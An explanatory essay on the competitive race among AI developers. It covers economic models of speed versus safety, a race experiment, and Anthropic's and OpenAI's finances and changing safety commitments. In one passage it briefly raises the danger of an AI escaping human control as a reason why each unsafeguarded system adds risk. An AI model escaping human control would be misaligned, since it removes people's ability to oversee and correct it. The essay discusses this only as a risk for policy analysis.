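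More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second by an average of a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With enmity at 1, the chance of disaster therefore averages 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Those figures assume that every team knows every other team's capability. If nobody knows any capability, even their own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. In that case, a team that cuts safety is certain to increase the danger but has only a small chance of deciding the race by doing so. But a team that knows it is behind cannot win unless it drops its precautions, and a leader that knows this has to cut its own. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about rivals can increase the danger. However, the teams in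 their model choose only once, so they cannot use the information to respond when a rival slows down.

### When extra resources make a race safer

Armstrong's teams can't become more productive during the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race in which developers can. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first to reach AGI, which the countries in RAND's model were also racing to build. Safety delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely when it arrives.

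When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving each firm more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but this lowers the chance of disaster when the number of firms is below a critical number and raises it when the number is above. The same critical number separates races in which AGI has a positive expected value for the firms from those in which it has a negative one.

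Firms may have reason to race towards something with a negative expected value. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a disaster is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 40 − 60, or −20. Losing to a rival is worth −60, because the loser faces the same danger and has no chance of the gain. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if its rivals are going ahead, it does better by trying to beat them. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

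An invented example shows why the effect of extra resources might depend on the number of firms. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 2 to the winner, every firm loses 1 in a disaster, and the chance of a safe outcome equals the share of its resources that the winner spends on safety. Firms discount the future at 5% a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would have about a 5% chance of reaching AGI each year. Extra resources then lower the chance of disaster if there are fewer than four firms and raise it if there are more. With two firms, making each ten times as productive lowers the chance from 31% to 27%. With eight, it raises the chance from 36% to 37%.

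On balance, the two firms want AGI to come sooner, which tempts them to hurry. Once they are more productive, AGI will come soon anyway, so they can spend a larger share on safety. Each of the eight firms has a small chance of winning but would suffer fully from any disaster, so it wants AGI to come later and holds back a little on speed. When its rivals become more productive, this restraint delays AGI by less, so it shifts resources to speed.

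This qualifies the fear that productivity gains from AI will crowd out safety. In the earlier model with two rivals, doubling the budget left the safety share unchanged. In this model the share can rise or fall, and a small group of developers may be safer when they are well funded than when they are short of money. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. But nobody has measured the critical number for real AI developers, so the model can't show whether their recent gains have made them more or less careful.

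*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, which it calls the "suicide region". In its model, a firm can invest in AGI now or later. Under some combinations of danger and competitive pressure, firms invest and release their systems as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is human extinction, after which no court could punish anyone. The argument is that smaller accidents and extinction would come from the same failure to control the AI, so a developer that fears paying for the accidents will also make extinction less likely.

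Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. The commitment has to be credible, since each firm would like its rivals to slow down while it keeps going. This may help explain why heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on development. According to Bueno de Mesquita, a firm may support common limits out of self-interest, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

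### When a firm stops

Real developers can watch their rivals and change course, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. As a firm's technology advances, the firm earns more and its rival earns less, but each advance also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk comes only from advancing, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

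If π is a firm's profit, t its level of technology and λ the disaster rate, the firm gains by continuing while its rival stands still as long as

(dπ/dt)/π > λ

The left side is the proportional increase in profit from advancing a little further. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profit by 3%, with 1% coming from customers paying more for a better product and 2% from customers taken from its rival. The firm then benefits from continuing until the risk of disaster reaches 3% a month. But if both firms continue, neither takes customers from the other, and each gains only 1%. Once the risk passes 1% a month, each firm's expected loss from disaster is greater than its gain from continuing.

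At 3%, however, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes any further, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this point is the furthest the technology can go, and that it always goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival were stuck at the starting point. Competition therefore makes firms accept too much danger, but not ignore it altogether.

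This reassuring result depends on the danger ending when development does. If the technology remains dangerous after everyone stops, a firm continues only if the percentage gain in its profits exceeds λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the existing risk of disaster, λ′ is the speed at which that risk is rising, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. Suppose r is 1% a month, and another month of development would raise profits by 2% and the monthly risk by 0.05 percentage points. If the existing risk is 1% a month, the ratio is 2.5% and the firm stops. If the existing risk is 4%, the ratio falls to 1% and the firm continues, because a firm that expects disaster anyway has less future profit to protect.

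### Slow detection and distrust

Until its rival notices, a firm that stops racing falls behind while the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a year of racing carries a 63% risk of disaster, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Racing until disaster is then possible only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. This threshold is lower if racing is more profitable or disaster is less likely.

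When detection is faster than this, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat beyond the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. If detection is fast, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose that, in the same example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and that otherwise the rival would never stop, whatever happened. The possible outcomes then depend on the average delay before a firm sees its rival stop.

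| Average delay in detection | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Willing firms both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 years | A willing firm can gain by stopping first, and a willing rival follows |

In the middle row, surprisingly, faster detection has made cooperation impossible. Suppose the two firms have agreed to stop on the same day. Either could break the agreement by continuing until it sees that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes three years, continuing until then means three more years of danger, so a firm may prefer to stop on the agreed day and hope the other does too. If confirmation takes only one year, waiting for it adds less danger. Both firms then continue while they wait for each other to stop, so neither stops.

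With even faster detection, a firm can safely stop first because a willing rival will soon follow. But even with instant detection and the same 8% trust, the chance that two willing firms never stop could be as high as 30%. The example is extreme, and nobody has measured how far AI developers trust one another. Still, it shows that better monitoring of them could backfire if it reduces what a firm loses by waiting without making it safe to stop first. Armstrong's warning concerned knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas this problem depends on how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

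### The contest and the hazard externality

A racing developer has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. It wants to take the prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates (the hazard externality). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in a detailed scenario in which three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, research on capability and research on safety. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

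When the three developers race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets one research share for all three, their joint payoff is highest when that share is 0.06%. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Even this rule does not take the public's interests into account.

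Slower development is safer in the scenario because safety researchers have more time to learn. A year of their work at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A moderate slowdown also adds little time, because computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. A developer that halves its research share to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. But if it does this alone, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 27%.

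Gan asks how much safety a developer must gain from a month's delay before it accepts the delay. Let r be the monthly discount rate, N the number of developers, π the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ a measure of how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative risk by at least r, or 0.25% in the scenario. A racing developer demands

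Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, κ at 7.5% and a prize worth half the industry's value, the requirement rises from 0.25% to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Each developer counts only a third of the danger from its own research, so the discount rate is multiplied by three, which raises the requirement to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds the other 7.5%.

How much of the danger comes from competition for the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, developers cut their research share to 0.33% and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If developers instead count all the danger from their own research but still compete for the prize, the chance drops from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest after that brings the remaining 39% of the improvement.

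The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the benefit of taking the prize from a rival. Gan therefore also reports the average of the results from the two orders, and repeats the calculation for a lower level of danger.

| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
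|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's average share | 65% | 44% |
| Hazard externality's average share | 35% | 56% |

The contest is the larger cause at 75%, but the hazard externality is larger at 25%. A policy that only weakened competition for the prize would therefore leave more of the problem unsolved if AI is less dangerous than the main scenario assumes.

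The chance of catastrophe again rises with more developers, from 53% when two are racing to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If one of three developers alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then drops from 75% to 57%, which is a little over a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring if it applied to all three. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which doesn't limit speed.

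In Gan's model, requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Developers respond to the lower danger by raising the share they put into research to 75%, which leaves no computing power for serving customers. This response is probably exaggerated, because developers in the model lose no income when they stop serving customers. A real company needs that income to pay for its computers.

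In the model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its research created. Developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan notes that this is an ideal case. Real developers publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

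### Where Gan's result fails

Gan's inputs are illustrative and don't measure any real developer or the danger from AI. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put exactly 50% of their computing power into capability research. This choice is part of the reason the contest plays such a large role. Discounting and the hazard externality can't explain such a fast race, so the contest accounts for the rest in the model.

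If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, developers won't choose 50% however strong the contest is, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher estimated the danger at 5% to 10%. Those answers aren't directly comparable with Gan's figure, which assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens and should therefore be higher. Still, anyone who thinks 10% is right for a full-speed takeoff can't use Gan's split between the two causes.

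The 50% assumption also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the danger, so each extra month exposes developers to more of it, which makes slowing down less attractive. If Gan instead keeps the contest as strong as in the main scenario, developers in a 12-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into capability research. The contest still accounts for about two thirds of the gap on average.

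A more basic assumption is that delay makes people safer. If safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, a slower takeoff would only prolong the use of dangerous AI. Racing developers would then have no reason to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

### An experiment with paired players

The models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a race game played for money. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at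 the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

Choosing Unsafe put players at risk of losing all their earnings from the race, but only if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum, and one who chose it half the time faced half of it. The table shows the expected earnings of two players who always chose Unsafe in a nine-round game. Two who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units, whatever the maximum risk.

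| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 7 | 56.4% |

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when always choosing it would have cost them most of their earnings. Some of these choices made sense, because against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win and carried at most a 10% risk of a setback. But if both players reason this way, neither gains a lead and both face some risk.

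Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, and the data didn't support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but almost the same share chose Unsafe in both cases. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it didn't.

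The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people played. Its members chose Unsafe more often than members of the other groups, but the cause is uncertain because the groups played at different times and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In the main regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and adjusted for nationality, the maximum risk had no statistically significant effect.

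The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which is more useful for suggesting ideas than for confirming them. Players were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and in one of the main regressions the odds more than doubled. Schelling's hockey players copy their opponents in the same way.

Even this finding depends partly on the method. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 90% in the main regression with the full set of interactions. In an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the increase was about 33% and not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked to take risks.

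The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe significantly more often only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and only in one version of the analysis. After a player had chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe. In the simplest regression that included position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Armstrong's model gives a good reason to expect a team that is behind to be reckless, but this experiment provides little support for that prediction.

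The design also limits what the experiment can show about competition. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group of people playing alone. Each player's risk threatened only their own earnings, so there was no hazard externality. A version in which one player's Unsafe choices could wipe out both players' earnings would come closer to the danger in the economists' models.

### If safety work also speeds development

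In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, any effort put into safety slows a developer down. Developers in Gan's model also divide a limited supply of computing power, but the share for safety is fixed and extra research takes computing power from customers. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can become safer only by stopping. Each model therefore assumes that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race, and much of the result follows from that assumption.

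Some safety work recovers its cost, and some also speeds development. If a developer makes its AI follow instructions more reliably, its engineers can hand more work to the AI without checking every line, so a race gives the developer a reason to improve reliability.

Suppose that in Armstrong's example the first 0.3 of safety didn't slow a team down. Both teams would then have at least that much, and the leader, whose capability is 0.2 higher, could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5 without risking its place. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%. But the pressure to limit any further safety would be as strong as before, because the leader still couldn't add more than 0.2 of the safety that slows it down without risking its place.

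Better safety research can also encourage developers to go faster. Suppose Gan's safety researchers become 25% more productive. If developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the chance at 66%.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, safety improves at a steady rate that firms don't control. AI is dangerous only when its capability is ahead of safety, and firms can slow down or speed up whenever they like. They face no risk if they advance no faster than safety does, a strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

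Suppose a month at full speed raises a firm's profit by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If being ahead of safety carries a constant risk of less than 0.5% a month, the firms race. Between 0.5% and 1%, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1%, the firms can keep pacing themselves, but a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

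If safety advances at nine tenths of the firms' top speed, these limits fall to 0.1% and 0.2%. A firm then gains little by racing, because it could go almost as fast without any danger. Faster progress in safety therefore makes restraint easier in this model, whereas it makes Gan's developers speed up. One reason for the difference is that these firms can slow down to let safety catch up and can punish a rival that races ahead, while Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period.

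Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop new models in secret and reveal them only at release. A rival can't punish a firm for getting ahead until it sees the new model, so the longer the delay before release, the larger the lead the firm can build. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is high, firms can keep pacing themselves however long the delay, because getting ahead of safety isn't worth the risk even if nobody notices.

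## What AI companies have promised and spent

Gan assumed that racing developers put 5% of their computing power into safety research. Real developers seldom publish such figures, but their finances have become easier to follow. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes mainly with Google and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and amendments gave outsiders their first detailed look at its accounts.

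### Revenue, computers and cash

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) gives the figure for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. The computing costs in the table for 2023 and 2025 are calculated from Huxiu's percentages, and the 2026 amount comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*.

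| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | about $430 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.3 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |

Huxiu gives 48% for the last period, probably because it leaves out part of the expense. On either figure, Anthropic spent more on computing in those six months than in all of 2025, but its revenue grew much faster. Most of the money for its computing used to come from investors and now comes from customers.

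Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing it books years ahead. It has also promised to spend about $895 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, over roughly two decades. Nearly all of that is for computing.

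Anthropic nevertheless still holds $131 billion in cash, having raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). How much of this is spare depends on how much the company needs to keep up with its rivals, and the size of its commitments suggests that it expects to need most of it.

In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent about $295 billion on buildings and equipment that year, and early in 2026 they forecast around $500 billion for the year ahead, much of it for AI data centres. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, according to Mills's *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026).

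### Whether cheaper computing raises spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. Something similar may be happening with AI. If the price of computing halves, customers spend 50% more in total if they buy three times as much, but 25% less if they buy only one and a half times as much.

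Developers have learned to do more with the same computers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan's figure includes the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. As a commenter there points out, the largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

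These savings didn't shrink Anthropic's bill, partly because looking for better algorithms also takes computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used in their models. Among those that took substantial resources to develop, the computing required doubled every year. Developers can therefore save on training one model and spend the savings on research for the next.

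Customers may also respond to lower prices by using AI more heavily. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models companies that build products on top of AI models. When the price of AI falls, these companies let it reason for longer and use more tools, so their total spending on it rises. Capability is a positional good in the paper's model, because customers care how capable an AI is compared with its competitors. A developer that stops improving its AI therefore loses money even though the AI works as well as before.

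Spending on AI has risen as computing has become more efficient, which the argument predicts. But AI also became much more useful, so customers might have spent more even if prices hadn't fallen. Revenue at the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*), and higher revenue pays for more computers. Zhang and Zhang calibrate a simulation but don't estimate how buyers respond to price alone.

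Higher spending on computing does not prove that rivalry wasted the gain, because some of the computers serve customers, who presumably get something for their money. The $5.0 billion that Anthropic paid for computing at short notice looks more like a cost of rivalry, since part of it bought access ahead of other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they could still outbid other users. As their share grows, they will have to bid against one another for the limited supply of chips.

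### Faster research at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses AI to develop AI. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company studying the effect. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. The main evidence is an index of test scores, which has risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier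 scores were too low or because it tunes its models to such tests less than others do.

METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

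Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Such secrecy protects Anthropic's lead and may slow the race a little, but the public has to take the assessment's conclusion on trust.

Anthropic could have used AI's help to keep its earlier pace with fewer people or to test each model for longer, but at least part of the gain went into building more capable models sooner. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down at the time. Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus as a plan to have AI take over its own improvement, with a warning that Anthropic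 will lose to its rivals if it fails. That supports rivalry as an explanation, although a developer without rivals would also want better models to sell. METR's index doesn't measure progress in safety research, which AI may have sped up as well.

The acceleration also tested a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In August the company reported publicly that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a doubling and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup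 of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the company's overall direction.

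### The share that goes to safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company estimated that research carried out by AI used about 12%. The two categories may overlap.

The 6% is a share of research and development computing, so it isn't directly comparable with Gan's 5%, which is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. If research and development used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety got 3% of the total. The 6% also covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects such figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.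 This implies that competition affects how Anthropic divides its computing power now, though it doesn't show how much.

Anthropic's spending on computing for safety has almost certainly risen since 2023. If only a quarter of its computing expense in the first half of 2026 was for research and development, and 6% of that went to safety, then safety got about $135 million in those six months. Anthropic's entire computing bill for an average six months of 2023 was about $215 million, so it would have had to spend more than 60% of that on safety to match. A dollar also buys more computing now than it did in 2023.

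No frontier developer publishes a yearly account of its spending on safety, so outsiders rely on partial counts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count left out people who worked on more immediate problems, such as preventing harmful answers. Researchers at Georgetown University classified about 2% of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 as safety research. That figure covers universities as well as companies, and companies don't publish all their research.

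People also disagree about what counts as safety. Researchers worried about the dangers of AI helped develop methods of training models on human feedback, which also made ChatGPT a much better product. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from both criminals and competitors. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise almost automatically as models become more capable. A company could therefore raise the share of resources it counts as safety by relabeling existing work.

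An outsider needs a fixed definition to detect this. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a definition that separates capabilities research from other research, and propose that companies record the purpose of each computing job. In their example, a developer under no pressure to slow down uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research and development, but they made that number up to illustrate the method.

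Testing time may be a better measure of a safety margin than spending. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automated tests and other improvements had made its checks faster. Both explanations may be true, but OpenAI could have kept the longer period and used the better tools to look for more dangers. Instead, it seems to have used a productivity gain in safety work to release the model earlier.

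### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time, so it did not grow as the company added more. According to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, the company's computers drew 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 0.04 gigawatts, so even if OpenAI had kept its word, the protected share would have fallen from 20% to about 2% in two years. The exact share depends on whether OpenAI counted computers it had ordered but not yet received.

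OpenAI apparently didn't keep this promise. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups so that safety would be part of all of them.

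The refusals were at least partly due to a shortage of chips caused by ChatGPT's popularity. Any chip the safety team used couldn't serve customers or train the next model, and competition from rivals made those uses more urgent. But internal politics probably mattered too. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and a team whose leader has lost influence is likely to lose arguments over resources even in a company without competitors.

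### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, specifies safeguards for models that could cause severe harm. In April 2025 the company added a clause allowing it to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before any adjustment, it would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

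OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards achieve less once a similar system is available without them. TechCrunch linked the change to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly. The clause would let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, and a company under pressure would itself decide whether the conditions had been met.

This reasoning is sounder for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for making a weapon, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little danger. But if the danger is that an AI escapes human control, each new system without safeguards adds another chance of that happening. RAND's model of the AI race leaves out this added danger.

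Rivalry is the reason for this clause, because it applies only when a competitor acts. Anthropic wrote a similar clause before OpenAI did. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to act.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

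In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. The company promised that if its models became dangerous faster than it could prepare the safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until it had caught up. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

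The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological and chemical weapons, even though the company wasn't certain the model was dangerous enough to require them. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the accompanying security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated employees who already had access to its systems.

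In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development even if other companies did not. It now distinguishes the steps it will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It still intends to delay development if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and outside experts review some of the reports.

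One reason Anthropic gave was that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". But the company also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

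Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from the share prospectus: that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

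If the race models are right, the case against pausing alone is weaker than Anthropic suggests. In Gan's scenario, a developer that slowed down alone still reduced the danger, partly because its rivals then slowed somewhat too. But that developer falls behind its rivals, which makes the promise hard to keep. Rivalry therefore explains most of the change in February. Problems with the tests were a separate cause, and would have made the old thresholds hard to apply even without competitors.

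The replacement has exposed Anthropic to criticism that it could have avoided by publishing less. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small employee survey. METR reviewed the August report more favourably. But reviewers can only criticise, whereas the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to stop if it reached a danger threshold without the required safeguards. When Anthropic met its threshold for accelerated research in November 2026, it was no longer bound by that promise.

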